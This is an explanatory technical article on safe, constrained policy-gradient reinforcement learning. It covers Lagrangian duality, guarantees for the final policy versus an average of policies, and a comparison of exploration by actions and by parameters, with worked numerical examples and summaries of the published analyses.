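# Safe policy-gradient reinforcement learning: guarantees for the final policy, and exploration by actions or by parameters

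## Constrained reinforcement learning and what a convergence guarantee says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Constrained reinforcement learning also requires one or more expected costs to stay at or below thresholds that the agent's designers set. Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car, which has to reach its destination and also avoid collisions, obey traffic rules and spare its engine.

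Designers can instead combine everything into one reward by subtracting each cost, multiplied by a weight they choose. But Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, point out that no simple relation connects a weight to the cost of the trained policy, so tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself. A limit on each cost states the requirement directly. In their test problem, an agent walks to a goal over one of two bridges. The shorter route crosses the unsafe bridge, and the agent must keep off that bridge with 99 per cent probability.

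### The constrained problem

At each time step, the agent observes the state s of the environment, takes an action a and receives a reward. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy is a rule with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, that gives an action or a distribution over actions in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is usually just below 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of an immediate one. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which appears in most of the bounds in this field.

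A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has, besides the reward, one or more cost functions, each with its own limit b_i. Costs add up over an episode with the same discounting. Let J_i(θ) stand for the expected total of cost i under the policy with parameters θ, and let J_0(θ) stand for the expected return with its sign reversed, so that lower is better throughout. The problem is then:

minimise J_0(θ) subject to J_i(θ) ≤ b_i for every i.

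A policy that meets all the limits is feasible. Many papers use an equivalent form, with a reward to maximise and a "utility" to keep above a threshold. Policy-gradient methods look for a good θ by estimating from sampled episodes how J_0 and the J_i change with the parameters, then adjusting the parameters in small steps.

The limits apply to expected costs, which are averages over episodes. If one episode in a thousand has a cost of 100 and the others have none, the expected cost is 0.1, and the policy meets a limit of 0.2 despite that one episode. Montenegro and colleagues concede that expected cost may not be a reliable measure of safe behaviour in safety-critical settings. Their convergence theorem covers limits on expected cost and does not in general carry over to alternatives such as a limit on the probability of an unsafe event or on the average cost of the worst few per cent of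 episodes.

A small example illustrates most of what follows. It has one state, and each episode lasts one step. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1; action B has reward 0 and cost 0. The limit on expected cost is 0.4. A policy is a single number p, the probability of playing A, so its expected return and expected cost are both p. The best feasible policy is p = 0.4. It meets the limit exactly, but 40 per cent of its episodes cost 1, which is two and a half times the limit.

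### Multipliers as prices

The standard way to handle the limits is to put a price on exceeding them. Each constraint receives a Lagrange multiplier λ_i ≥ 0, and the Lagrangian adds the priced excess to the objective:

L(θ, λ) = J_0(θ) + Σ λ_i (J_i(θ) − b_i).

Consider the maximum of L over the multipliers for a given policy. If the policy exceeds some limit, raising that limit's multiplier increases L without bound. If the policy is feasible, the maximum is J_0, reached by setting the multiplier to zero for every limit with slack. Minimising this maximum over policies is therefore equivalent to solving the original problem. This form is useful because, for fixed multipliers, L is (up to a constant) the objective of an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward at each step is the original reward minus λ_i times each cost, so any standard algorithm can be applied to it.

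In the two-action example L(p, λ) = −p + λ(p − 0.4). The table gives its value for three policies and three prices.

| Policy | Return | Expected cost | L at λ = 0.5 | L at λ = 1 | L at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (p = 1) | 1 | 1 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| p = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Always B (p = 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The best policy always plays A when the multiplier λ is below 1 and never plays it when λ is above 1. At λ = 1, A's reward and its weighted cost cancel. The pair p = 0.4, λ = 1 is a saddle point because no other policy lowers L at that λ, and no other λ raises L for that policy. It is the only saddle point here, so the optimal multiplier is 1.

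*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that if a limit rises by δ, the best achievable return rises by at most δ times the optimal multiplier. In the example, raising the limit from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the best return from 0.4 to 0.5, or one unit of return per unit of permitted cost. Raising the limit beyond 1 doesn't increase the best return, because the agent already plays A every time.

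### Strong duality and Slater's condition

In the dual problem, one finds the policy that minimises L for each choice of multipliers, then chooses the multipliers for which that minimum is highest. This problem is convenient because it is always convex and has only one unknown per constraint. Its value never exceeds that of the original problem, and strong duality means that the two values are equal. In the example, the minimum of L over policies is 0.6λ − 1 for λ up to 1 and −0.4λ beyond, so it peaks at −0.4 when λ = 1. This equals J_0 at the best feasible policy, so strong duality holds.

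Paternain and colleagues proved that strong duality holds for CMDPs when rewards and costs are bounded, the search runs over all policies, and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). This result is far from obvious, because strong duality usually follows from convexity, which CMDPs generally lack. Ding and colleagues construct a small CMDP in which the return is not a concave function of the policy parameters and the set of feasible parameters is not convex, so a point halfway between two feasible parameter vectors can be infeasible.

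The proof works with visitation frequencies instead of policy parameters. Each policy spends a discounted share of time on each state-action pair, and the expected return and costs are linear in those shares. The set of shares that policies can produce is convex, so for any two policies and any weights, there is a third policy whose return and costs are the weighted averages of theirs. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the cost limits, and a standard theorem of convex analysis then shows that the duality gap is zero.

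In practice, the search covers only the policies that a given parametrisation can express. If that class comes within ε of every policy in every state, Paternain and colleagues find that the remaining error is proportional to ε/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies the representation error by 100. A rich network may keep this error small, but a class of deterministic policies might not. If the example allows only "always A" and "always B", the best feasible return is 0 while the dual problem still has the value −0.4, so the gap equals the entire possible gain. Montenegro and colleagues assume that a saddle point exists within the chosen class. They describe the usual alternative as assuming Slater's condition and a class that covers all Markovian policies (those that act on the current state alone).

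Slater's condition has a second use, which is to keep the optimal multiplier from being arbitrarily large. Take a policy that stays below the limit by a margin ξ, and call it the safe policy. At the optimal multiplier λ* the safe policy cannot have a lower Lagrangian than the best feasible policy does, so J_0(best) ≤ J_0(safe) − λ* ξ, and rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (J_0(safe) − J_0(best)) / ξ.

The Lagrange multiplier is at most the return lost by moving from the best policy to the safe policy, divided by the slack gained. In the example, the safe policy "always B" has J_0 = 0 and a margin of 0.4, and the best policy has J_0 = −0.4. The bound is therefore 0.4/0.4 = 1, and the multiplier equals it.

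*A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) stresses that this bound is explicit, so an algorithm can confine its multipliers to a known interval. Ding and colleagues use the interval from 0 to 2/((1 − γ)ξ), which can be computed without knowing the best return. The one-step example does not involve γ, and the interval is 0 to 5. If the limit were 0.01 instead of 0.4, the interval would be 0 to 200, although the optimal multiplier would still be 1. With a limit of 0, no policy has any slack, and every multiplier from 1 upwards is optimal. Requiring some slack is a mild condition in most applications, but the bound is loose when the slack is small.

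### Why the best policy is random

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one may not. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, treat the need to output a random policy efficiently as a central difficulty. In the two-action example, one deterministic policy breaks the limit and the other earns nothing. The best return the limit allows lies between theirs, and only a policy that mixes the actions can reach it. More generally, a limit on expected cost rules out some achievable combinations of return and cost, and the best one left often lies at the limit, between those of deterministic policies. Randomness is unnecessary if a deterministic policy achieves that best combination, or if the limit does not bind.

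*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two states, Left and Right, whose only optimal policy is random. The choice of action matters only in the Left state, where moving right earns reward but uses up slack in the constraint, and staying put does neither. Episodes that start in the Right state earn both reward and slack. If three quarters of episodes start in the Left state and only the first step counts, the optimal policy stays put with probability 2/3. This probability changes with the share of episodes that start in the Left state. A CMDP may therefore have no single policy that is best from every starting state. Ordinary decision processes always have such a policy, and many of their convergence proofs rely on it.

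When the optimal policy must be random, it also isn't enough to find the optimal multiplier and then solve the ordinary unconstrained problem with that multiplier fixed. In the example, all policies have the same Lagrangian at λ = 1, so knowing the optimal multiplier doesn't help to find p. A standard solver would typically return a deterministic policy, and both deterministic policies are wrong. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) states the general fact that the policies minimising the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier always include the optimal policies of the constrained problem, but may include others too. Its example is an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region, measured by long-run averages without discounting. At the optimal multipliers,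 the reward including the multiplier terms is the same in every region, so every policy is optimal for the Lagrangian, even one that never leaves the first region and so violates a constraint.

### What "converges" can mean

A convergence theorem is a statement about the sequence of policies that a training run produces. Theorems with similar wording can give very different guarantees.

Some guarantees establish only convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes and small changes to the parameters no longer help. Suppose the two-action policy has one parameter θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of the return is p(1 − p). At θ = −7 the slope is about 0.001, so the policy is nearly stationary, even though it almost never plays A and earns almost none of the available 0.4. Global convergence means convergence to the best feasible policy in the class, and proving it takes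 a further condition, such as gradient domination, under which a small gradient implies a nearly optimal value. Ding and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most earlier theory for policy-gradient methods on CMDPs reached only stationary points, or held only in the limit of infinitely many updates. A result that holds only in the limit doesn't bound how bad the policy may be after any finite amount of training.

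Convergence results that give a rate usually guarantee an ε-optimal policy, one whose return is within ε of the best and whose expected costs exceed no limit by more than ε. With ε = 0.05, p in the example can be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45, and the upper half of that range violates the limit of 0.4. The usual fix is to train with a tighter limit. With a limit of 0.35, the same guarantee keeps p between 0.30 and 0.40, but the policy loses some return.

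An average-iterate guarantee holds for the average over all policies in the run, or for a policy drawn at random from them. The constraint bound in the 2022 theorem of Ding and colleagues averages the signed excess over all iterations before discarding negative values, so slack at one time cancels violation at another. In a run of 100 policies where 40 always play A and 60 always play B, the average return is 0.4, which is optimal, and the average cost is 0.4, which meets the limit. But every policy, including the last, either exceeds the limit by 0.6 or earns nothing. Primal-dual methods, which update policy and multipliers in turn or together, can oscillate in much this way.

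One can deploy the mixture itself. If the system draws a new policy for every episode, the mixture in this example behaves just like p = 0.4. If it instead draws once and keeps the result, it has a 40 per cent chance of using "always A" permanently. Lu and colleagues object that a mixture requires storing every intermediate policy and satisfies the constraints only in expectation over the draw. Averaging the parameters does not solve the problem. With θ = 7 for A and θ = −7 for B, the weighted average is −1.4, which gives p of about 0.20 instead of 0.4.

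A last-iterate guarantee bounds the return and costs of the final policy, which is the one people normally deploy. The theorem of Montenegro and colleagues gives such a guarantee, with negative excess discarded before any averaging, so slack in one training run cannot make up for a violation in another. The bound still holds only in expectation over the randomness of training, so a single run can end up worse than the bound.

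Even the strongest guarantee for the last policy doesn't constrain the earlier ones, which also acted in the environment to generate data. In the example, a run that starts by choosing between the actions with equal probability has an expected cost of 0.5, which is already over the limit. If it then spends 1,000 episodes at p = 0.9 before settling at p = 0.4, its last-iterate error is zero, but those 1,000 episodes have a total cost of about 900, where the limit allowed 400. An average-iterate bound counts the early episodes but lets later ones offset them, so 1,250 further episodes at p = 0 would bring the average cost back to exactly 0.4. Staying within the limit doesn't ensure convergence either, since a run that always plays B never exceeds the limit but doesn't converge to a useful policy. Safety during training requires a bound on the excess cost at each step, or on the total excess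 without letting steps below the limit offset those above it.

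## Two ways to explore: varying actions or varying parameters

During training, an agent has to vary its behaviour to find out what rewards and costs different choices bring. In action-based exploration, the policy is random, and the agent draws a new action from it at every step. In parameter-based exploration, the agent draws the policy's parameters at the start of each episode and keeps them until the episode ends. These parameters come from a distribution called a hyperpolicy, which training adjusts instead of a single policy. Both approaches estimate their gradient with the same formula, applied to different random quantities.

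### The score-function gradient

Suppose a random quantity x has a density q_v(x) that depends on adjustable parameters v, and each outcome x yields a number f(x). Training needs the gradient, with respect to v, of the average of f. Since ∇q = q ∇log q,

∇E[f(x)] = ∫ f(x) ∇q_v(x) dx = ∫ f(x) q_v(x) ∇log q_v(x) dx = E[f(x) ∇log q_v(x)].

The vector ∇log q_v(x), called the score, points in the direction that makes the outcome x more likely. To estimate the gradient, one draws x several times, multiplies each score by f(x) and averages the products. This doesn't require the derivative of f, so f can be the return from a simulator or a physical robot whose workings nobody has modelled.

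The score averages to zero because a density integrates to 1 whatever v is. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from f therefore leaves the expected estimate unchanged but can greatly reduce its variance.

In a constrained problem, f can be an episode's return or its total for any one cost. The scores are the same in each case, so one batch of episodes gives gradient estimates for the return and every cost, and hence for the Lagrangian. In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) set up the constrained problem for both kinds of exploration. They note that other policy-gradient work on CMDPs had explored only through actions.

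### Randomness in the actions

In action-based exploration, x is the whole trajectory of states and actions. Its density is a product that contains the probability of the starting state and, for each step, the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on θ. The score of an episode is therefore

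Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t),

with one term for each step. The environment's transition probabilities drop out, so the agent does not need to know them.

REINFORCE multiplies this sum by the episode's return. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced it for neural networks with random units and showed that its weight changes follow the gradient of expected reward on average.

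GPOMDP (Baxter and Bartlett, 2001) removes some of the noise in REINFORCE's gradient estimate. An action cannot affect a reward that the agent has already received, so the product of a reward and a later score averages to zero. GPOMDP leaves these products out and multiplies the discounted reward at step t only by the scores of steps 0 to t. Its estimate has the same expected value as REINFORCE's and usually a lower variance.

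### Randomness in the parameters

In parameter-based exploration, the agent first draws θ from a hyperpolicy ν_ρ, where ρ stands for the parameters that training adjusts, and then runs an episode with θ fixed. The joint density of θ and the trajectory is ν_ρ(θ) times the density of the trajectory given θ. Only the hyperpolicy depends on ρ, so the estimate from one episode is

∇_ρ log ν_ρ(θ) × (return of the episode).

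This method is called policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE). Each episode has one score, however long it lasts. In *Parameter-exploring policy gradients*, Sehnke, Osendorfer and colleagues (2010) argued that sampling in parameter space gives lower-variance gradient estimates than regular policy-gradient methods. They reported better results than those methods on several control tasks, including keeping a humanoid robot standing.

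The policy can be deterministic, since the hyperpolicy already supplies the randomness. It also need not be differentiable, because the formula doesn't use its derivative. For example, a policy might brake whenever the distance to an obstacle falls below θ metres. A small change in θ usually leaves the action unchanged, so the derivative of the action with respect to θ is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to improve the policy. PGPE can still train θ by drawing several thresholds and comparing the returns of whole episodes.

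The expected cost under a hyperpolicy is an average over both the drawn parameters and the episodes. A hyperpolicy can therefore meet a cost limit even if some policies drawn from it exceed the limit for an entire episode.

### White noise, and one estimate of each kind

A common way to build either kind of exploration is to start from a deterministic policy μ_θ and add noise. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) defines white noise in d dimensions as a random vector ε with mean zero and an expected squared length of at most dσ². Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every component meets this definition. Successive draws must be independent, but the components within one draw may be correlated.

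A white-noise policy adds noise to the action of a deterministic policy μ_θ, taking μ_θ(s) + ε with a new ε at every step. A white-noise hyperpolicy draws ε once per episode, and the agent then follows the deterministic policy with parameters θ + ε. In both cases, one can switch the noise off after training and deploy μ_θ.

Consider the linear policy a = θs, where s and θ are single numbers, with Gaussian noise ε of variance σ². The score is εs/σ² when the noise is added to the action and ε/σ² when it is added to the parameter. The factor s is the derivative of the action with respect to θ.

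A two-step task illustrates both estimates. The state starts at 1, each action adds to it, and the reward at each step is minus the square of the new state, with no discounting. The best policy has θ = −1, which brings the state to zero in one step. Suppose the current value is θ = −0.5 and the noise is σ = 0.1 for both estimates.

| | Action-based | Parameter-based |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | −0.1, then 0.1 | −0.1, once |
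| Actions | −0.6, −0.1 | −0.6, −0.24 |
| States reached | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.16 |
| Rewards | −0.16, −0.09 | −0.16, −0.0256 |
| Scores | −10, 4 | −10 |
| Gradient estimate | REINFORCE 1.5; GPOMDP 2.14 | PGPE 1.86 |

REINFORCE multiplies the summed score, −6, by the return, −0.25. GPOMDP multiplies the first reward by −10 and the second by −6, then adds the results. PGPE multiplies its score, −10, by the return of its own episode, −0.1856. If the task also had a cost of a² per step, the PGPE episode would have a total cost of 0.4176, and multiplying this by the same score would give a cost gradient estimate of −4.18.

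All three return estimates have the wrong sign. The exact gradient is −1.51 with action noise and −1.56 with parameter noise, so θ should fall towards −1, but a step along any of these estimates would raise it. Every reward in this task is negative, so each estimate pushes θ away from the noise the agent drew. The push is stronger after a bad draw than after a good one, and only the average over many episodes gives the right direction. Using the noiseless return of −0.3125 as a baseline makes both the REINFORCE estimate (−0.38) and the PGPE estimate (−1.27) negative.

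Another remedy is to draw parameters in pairs, θ + ε and θ − ε. With ε = 0.1 instead of −0.1, the return is −0.4896 and the estimate is −4.90. The two estimates average −1.52, close to the exact value. Sehnke and colleagues found the largest improvement from PGPE when they drew parameters in such pairs. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019) explain in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* that action noise can't be paired this way in a random environment, because two episodes may reach different states at step t, so one can't try opposite actions from the same state.

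For this small task, the standard deviation of a single-episode gradient estimate can be calculated exactly, and is about 4.9 for REINFORCE, 4.3 for GPOMDP and 4.6 for PGPE. Without a baseline, each method takes roughly 800 to 1,000 episodes to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gradient. The choice between them hardly matters for a task with two steps and one parameter.

Within an episode, action noise makes the agent jitter, and the agent may act differently each time it returns to the same state. Parameter noise keeps behaviour consistent throughout the episode. In the linear policy, its effect on the action is proportional to the state, so the effect is zero at s = 0. *State-dependent exploration* makes action noise a function of the state, which for linear policies amounts to parameter-based exploration, according to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*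 (2021).

### Variance and smoothness

The number of episodes that training takes depends mainly on the variance of the gradient estimate and the smoothness constant of the objective. The smoothness constant limits how fast the gradient can change as the parameters move. If it is large, a gradient is reliable only close to where it was estimated, so training has to take short steps.

Montenegro and colleagues bound both properties for each kind of exploration. In the table, R is the largest absolute reward per step, d_A the number of action dimensions, d_Θ the number of policy parameters, and N the number of episodes in a batch. L_μ limits how far the action can move per unit change in the parameters. The entries assume Gaussian noise that is independent across components and has the same spread in each.

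| | GPOMDP (action noise σ_A) | PGPE (parameter noise σ_P) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, at most | R² d_A L_μ² / (N σ_A² (1 − γ)³) | R² d_Θ / (N σ_P² (1 − γ)²) |
| Smoothness constant for a linear policy, at most | R (d_A + 1) L_μ² / (σ_A² (1 − γ)²) | R (d_Θ + 1) / (σ_P² (1 − γ)) |

The variance bounds depend on how many scores each estimator uses. PGPE uses a single score, ε/σ_P², whose expected squared length is d_Θ/σ_P². The bound multiplies this by the squared return, which is at most R²/(1 − γ)². In GPOMDP, each step contributes a score with an expected squared length of at most d_A L_μ²/σ_A². Scores from different steps are uncorrelated, so their expected squared lengths add up over an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which produces the extra factor 1/(1 − γ). Zhao and colleagues had already shown in 2011 that the variance of PGPE depends less on task length than the variance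 of REINFORCE does.

The two bounds in the PGPE column don't depend on any property of the policy, so they hold even for a policy that jumps, such as the braking rule. The GPOMDP bounds require a policy whose actions change gradually with θ. If the policy is not linear, the GPOMDP smoothness bound also has a term of order √d_A/σ_A for the policy's curvature.

All four bounds grow as 1/σ², so halving the noise quadruples each bound. This is because, as in the worked example, a perturbation of typical size σ has a score of typical size 1/σ. More noise makes learning easier by this measure, but it moves the objective further from the performance of the noiseless policy and can raise costs during training.

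Both objectives have a smoothness constant of order 1/(1 − γ)³, whatever σ, d_A and d_Θ are, if the reward and the logarithm of the transition density change smoothly with the action and the policy changes smoothly with its parameters. Deterministic dynamics, including those of the worked example, do not meet these conditions because they have no transition density. Even dynamics with Gaussian noise in the next state can fail them, since the logarithm of a Gaussian density becomes arbitrarily steep far from the centre.

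The two properties combine in a convergence theorem that assumes gradient domination and covers problems without cost limits. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of episodes that brings the expected return of the last policy or hyperpolicy within ε of the best is then proportional to

(smoothness constant) × (variance for a single episode) / ε³,

plus an error that does not shrink if gradient domination holds only approximately. Without the smooth-environment condition, Montenegro and colleagues state sample complexities of order d_Θ²/(σ_P⁴(1 − γ)⁴ε³) for PGPE and d_A²/(σ_A⁴(1 − γ)⁵ε³) for GPOMDP. At a fixed ε, halving σ multiplies either number by 16. The PGPE figure is more pessimistic than it has to be: multiplying the two bounds in the table gives (1 − γ)³ in the denominator, but the theorem uses a looser smoothness constant with one more factor of 1/(1 − γ).

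These results require a fixed noise level σ, but practitioners often learn σ along with the other parameters. If σ shrinks towards zero, the noise-based smoothness bound grows without limit and the proof no longer applies. Montenegro and colleagues know of no satisfactory theory for noise that varies during training.

### Long episodes or many parameters

Dividing the GPOMDP variance bound by the PGPE bound gives

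(d_A / d_Θ) × (L_μ σ_P / σ_A)² × 1/(1 − γ).

The middle factor compares the two noise levels. In a linear policy, parameter noise shifts each component of the action by σ_P times the length of the state vector, and the largest such shift is L_μ σ_P. Setting σ_A = L_μ σ_P therefore disturbs the actions about equally in both methods, and the middle factor becomes 1. PGPE then has the lower bound when

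d_Θ < d_A / (1 − γ).

The right-hand side is roughly how many random numbers action-based exploration draws in an episode, one per action dimension per step. Parameter-based exploration draws one per parameter. The method that draws fewer has the lower bound. With two action dimensions and γ = 0.99, the two bounds are equal at 200 parameters. For a linear policy with eight inputs, which has 16 parameters, PGPE's bound is 12.5 times lower. For a neural network with 20,000 parameters, GPOMDP's bound is 100 times lower.

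Vemula and colleagues attribute the advantage that action-based methods have with large policies to the policy's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the actions with respect to the parameters. This matrix is known exactly because the designer wrote the policy. Suppose a linear policy has 1,000 parameters and a single action. An action-based method only has to learn whether the action should be higher or lower, and the Jacobian converts that into a change for all 1,000 parameters. A parameter-based method doesn't use the Jacobian, so it has to search 1,000 dimensions by trial for a good direction.

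Their own bounds, for somewhat different algorithms, lead to a similar conclusion. The parameter-based algorithm tries pairs of opposite perturbations and needs on the order of d_Θ²/ε³ samples. The action-based one perturbs a single randomly chosen action per episode and needs on the order of d_A²H⁴/ε⁴, where H is the number of steps. ε limits the squared length of the gradient, so the guarantee covers only stationary points. The analysis also assumes that the total cost of an episode stays below a constant that does not grow with H, so the factor H⁴ does not come from longer episodes having larger total costs. Parameter-based search has the smaller bound when d_Θ is below d_A H²/√ε, a much wider range than the variance comparison gives. Part of that difference arises because only the parameter-based algorithm can use pairs.

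Experiments by Vemula and colleagues agree with the general pattern. They trained a network with 21,840 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, where the only feedback was a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each episode lasted one step, and REINFORCE learned faster than a parameter-based random search. They then trained linear policies on two simulated robots, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, with episodes of different lengths up to 200 steps. The action-based method did better on short episodes and the parameter-based method did better on longer ones.

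Montenegro and colleagues compared GPOMDP and PGPE on the same two robots and a third, Hopper, again with linear policies. They ran 2,000 updates of 100 episodes each, tried noise variances from 0.01 to 100, and measured the return with the noise switched off. PGPE found the better policy on Swimmer, which had 200 steps per episode and the fewest parameters. GPOMDP did better on Hopper and HalfCheetah, which had 100 steps and more parameters.

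The HalfCheetah result shows why the threshold should not be read literally. A linear policy with 17 inputs and six actions has 102 parameters, while action-based exploration draws 600 random numbers in 100 steps. By this count PGPE should have done better, but GPOMDP did. The bounds describe the worst case, and a method can do much better than its bound. The calculation also assumes matched noise, whereas each method ran at its own best noise level. The bounds are a reasonable guide when the two counts differ by orders of magnitude, but not when they are within a factor of ten.

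Action-based exploration has another theoretical advantage. The noisy policy satisfies an approximate form of gradient domination under Fisher non-degeneracy, which requires every direction of parameter change to alter the action distribution by at least a fixed amount. Montenegro and colleagues know of no equivalent for parameter-based exploration, so a proof for PGPE has to derive gradient domination another way, for example from the underlying deterministic policy.

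### History: parameter noise in deep networks

Parameter-based exploration reached deep reinforcement learning in 2017 and 2018. Plappert and colleagues explored by adding noise to the parameters of deep policy networks, and Fortunato and colleagues trained networks with noisy weights. *Variational Adaptive-Newton Method for Explorative Learning* (2017) applied a learned Gaussian distribution over parameters to an existing algorithm for continuous control. The approach is attractive, according to the paper, because a small change in a parameter can produce a large change in behaviour. These methods aimed to maximise reward without cost limits, so they belong more to the history of exploration than to the theory of constrained learning.

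In 2017, Salimans and colleagues trained policy networks with evolution strategies. Their algorithm perturbs all the weights with Gaussian noise, runs an episode with each perturbed network and moves the weights towards the perturbations that scored well. With fixed noise, PGPE uses the same gradient estimate. Vemula and colleagues cite this work as one of several in which parameter-based search outperformed leading action-based methods on long tasks. The policy networks have far more parameters than the linear policies in the comparisons above, and researchers have since applied evolution strategies to language models, which are even larger. The bounds on the number of episodes become very loose at such sizes, but they are upper bounds, so a large value doesn't mean that a method will fail. If only a few directions in parameter space affect the return, the search is easier than the number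 of parameters suggests.

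## 2017 to 2021: guarantees for an average of policies

A simple way to train with the Lagrangian L is to update the policy with gradient steps that lower L, while raising each multiplier when its cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit. Chow and colleagues used this scheme in 2017 for limits on percentile risk, and Tessler and colleagues used it in 2019 for reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO). Ding and colleagues describe both convergence results as asymptotic and local, so neither bounds the error after a given number of updates.

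Classical proofs of this kind use two time scales. The multiplier moves in much smaller steps than the policy, so the policy has time to adapt before the multiplier changes much. In their 2023 paper on last-iterate convergence, Ding and colleagues object that such methods are hard to tune, and that an asymptotic result allows arbitrarily slow convergence, with oscillation and overshooting for any finite time. In 2019, Paternain and colleagues instead solved for the best policy at each multiplier before updating the multiplier. Their convergence proof assumes a solver for that inner problem, which is itself nonconvex. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a widely used method from 2017, also had no global guarantee.

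### The natural policy gradient primal-dual method

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave what they believe is the first finite-time guarantee for a primal-dual policy method on discounted CMDPs. Their method, NPG-PD, changes the policy and the multiplier once each per iteration. With one cost and a limit b, the updates are

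θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η₁ F(θ_t)⁺ ∇_θ L(θ_t, λ_t)

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η₂ (J_1(θ_t) − b), clipped to the interval from 0 to 2/((1 − γ)ξ).

The original constraint keeps a utility above a threshold, and setting the utility to 1 minus the cost gives the form above. η₁ and η₂ are step sizes, and ξ is the slack of some safe policy. F is the Fisher information matrix, which is the score vector times its transpose, averaged over the states and actions that the policy produces. F⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of F. F measures how much each change in the parameters alters the action distribution. Multiplying the ordinary gradient by F⁺ gives the natural policy gradient, which takes larger steps in directions that hardly affect behaviour.

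In the two-action example with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the slope of the return and the Fisher information both equal p(1 − p). The natural gradient divides the slope by the Fisher information, so it is 1 at every θ, including θ = −7, where the ordinary gradient is nearly zero.

The convergence theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions and a softmax policy, which has one parameter per state-action pair and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of those parameters. The policy update then becomes

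π_{t+1}(a | s) ∝ π_t(a | s) exp(η₁ A_t(s, a)/(1 − γ)).

A_t(s, a) is the advantage of action a, computed for the reward minus λ_t times the cost. It measures the gain from taking a once in state s and then following the current policy, instead of following that policy from the start. In the example, an update with the theorem's step size η₁ = 2 log 2 multiplies the odds of playing A by 4^(1 − λ), so a run that starts at p = 0.5 and λ = 0 moves to p = 0.8 in one update.

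The theorem also assumes rewards and costs between 0 and 1, Slater's condition with a known ξ, and exact values for the gradient and the expected cost. It needs no coverage assumption. With T updates, η₁ = 2 log|A| and η₂ = (1 − γ)/√T, where |A| is the number of actions, it gives

average shortfall in return ≤ 4 / ((1 − γ)² √T)

excess of the average cost over the limit ≤ (1/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)² √T).

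Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² updates, with large constants. At γ = 0.9, where the return can be at most 10, bringing the first bound down to 0.1 takes 16 million updates.

Later accounts differ on whether this rate depends on the sizes of the state and action spaces. In the original theorem it does not, and log|A| enters only through the step size. The confusion may come from a second theorem in the later version by Ding and colleagues, which covers a primal-dual method with the ordinary gradient. Its bound is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions and shrinks only as T^(−1/4). The theorem also requires an initial policy whose return is at least that of the best feasible one. For NPG-PD, the number of updates does not depend on these sizes, but the computation per update does, because each update needs the advantage of every action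 in every state.

For general policy classes such as neural networks, the 2020 paper proved a rate of 1/√T for the return but only T^(−1/4) for the constraint, plus an error term for what the class cannot represent. The later version improved the constraint rate to 1/√T and reduced the number of sampled episodes from order 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε⁴. In a simulated CMDP with 20 states and 10 actions, the sampled version of NPG-PD with 100 rollouts per update performed about as well as the dual descent method of Paternain and colleagues, which needed roughly ten times as much computation.

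### Why the average converges

The proof compares each policy with the best feasible policy at the current price. Let D_t be L(θ_t, λ_t) minus the Lagrangian of the best feasible policy at λ_t. The policy update has the same form as multiplicative weights, a classical algorithm for repeated decisions. Each update moves the policy closer to the best feasible one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action distributions, by an amount proportional to D_t, apart from a correction. The divergence starts at no more than log|A| and can't become negative, so the D_t cannot stay large for long. Ding and colleagues obtain

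average of D_t ≤ log|A|/(η₁T) + 1/((1 − γ)²T) + 2η₂/(1 − γ)³.

Choosing η₁ proportional to log|A| cancels the logarithm, so the final bound does not depend on the number of actions. The last term arises because the Lagrange multiplier changes while the policy is still adapting to it.

D_t is the shortfall in return plus λ_t times the difference in cost, so a policy with low return and low cost could still have a small D_t. The multiplier update limits this effect by lowering λ_t when the cost is below b, so λ_t cannot stay high for long while the cost remains below b. Expanding the square of λ_{t+1} and summing over all updates shows that the average of λ_t(J_1(θ_t) − b) is at least −η₂/(2(1 − γ)²). Adding this to the bound on D_t bounds the average shortfall in return.

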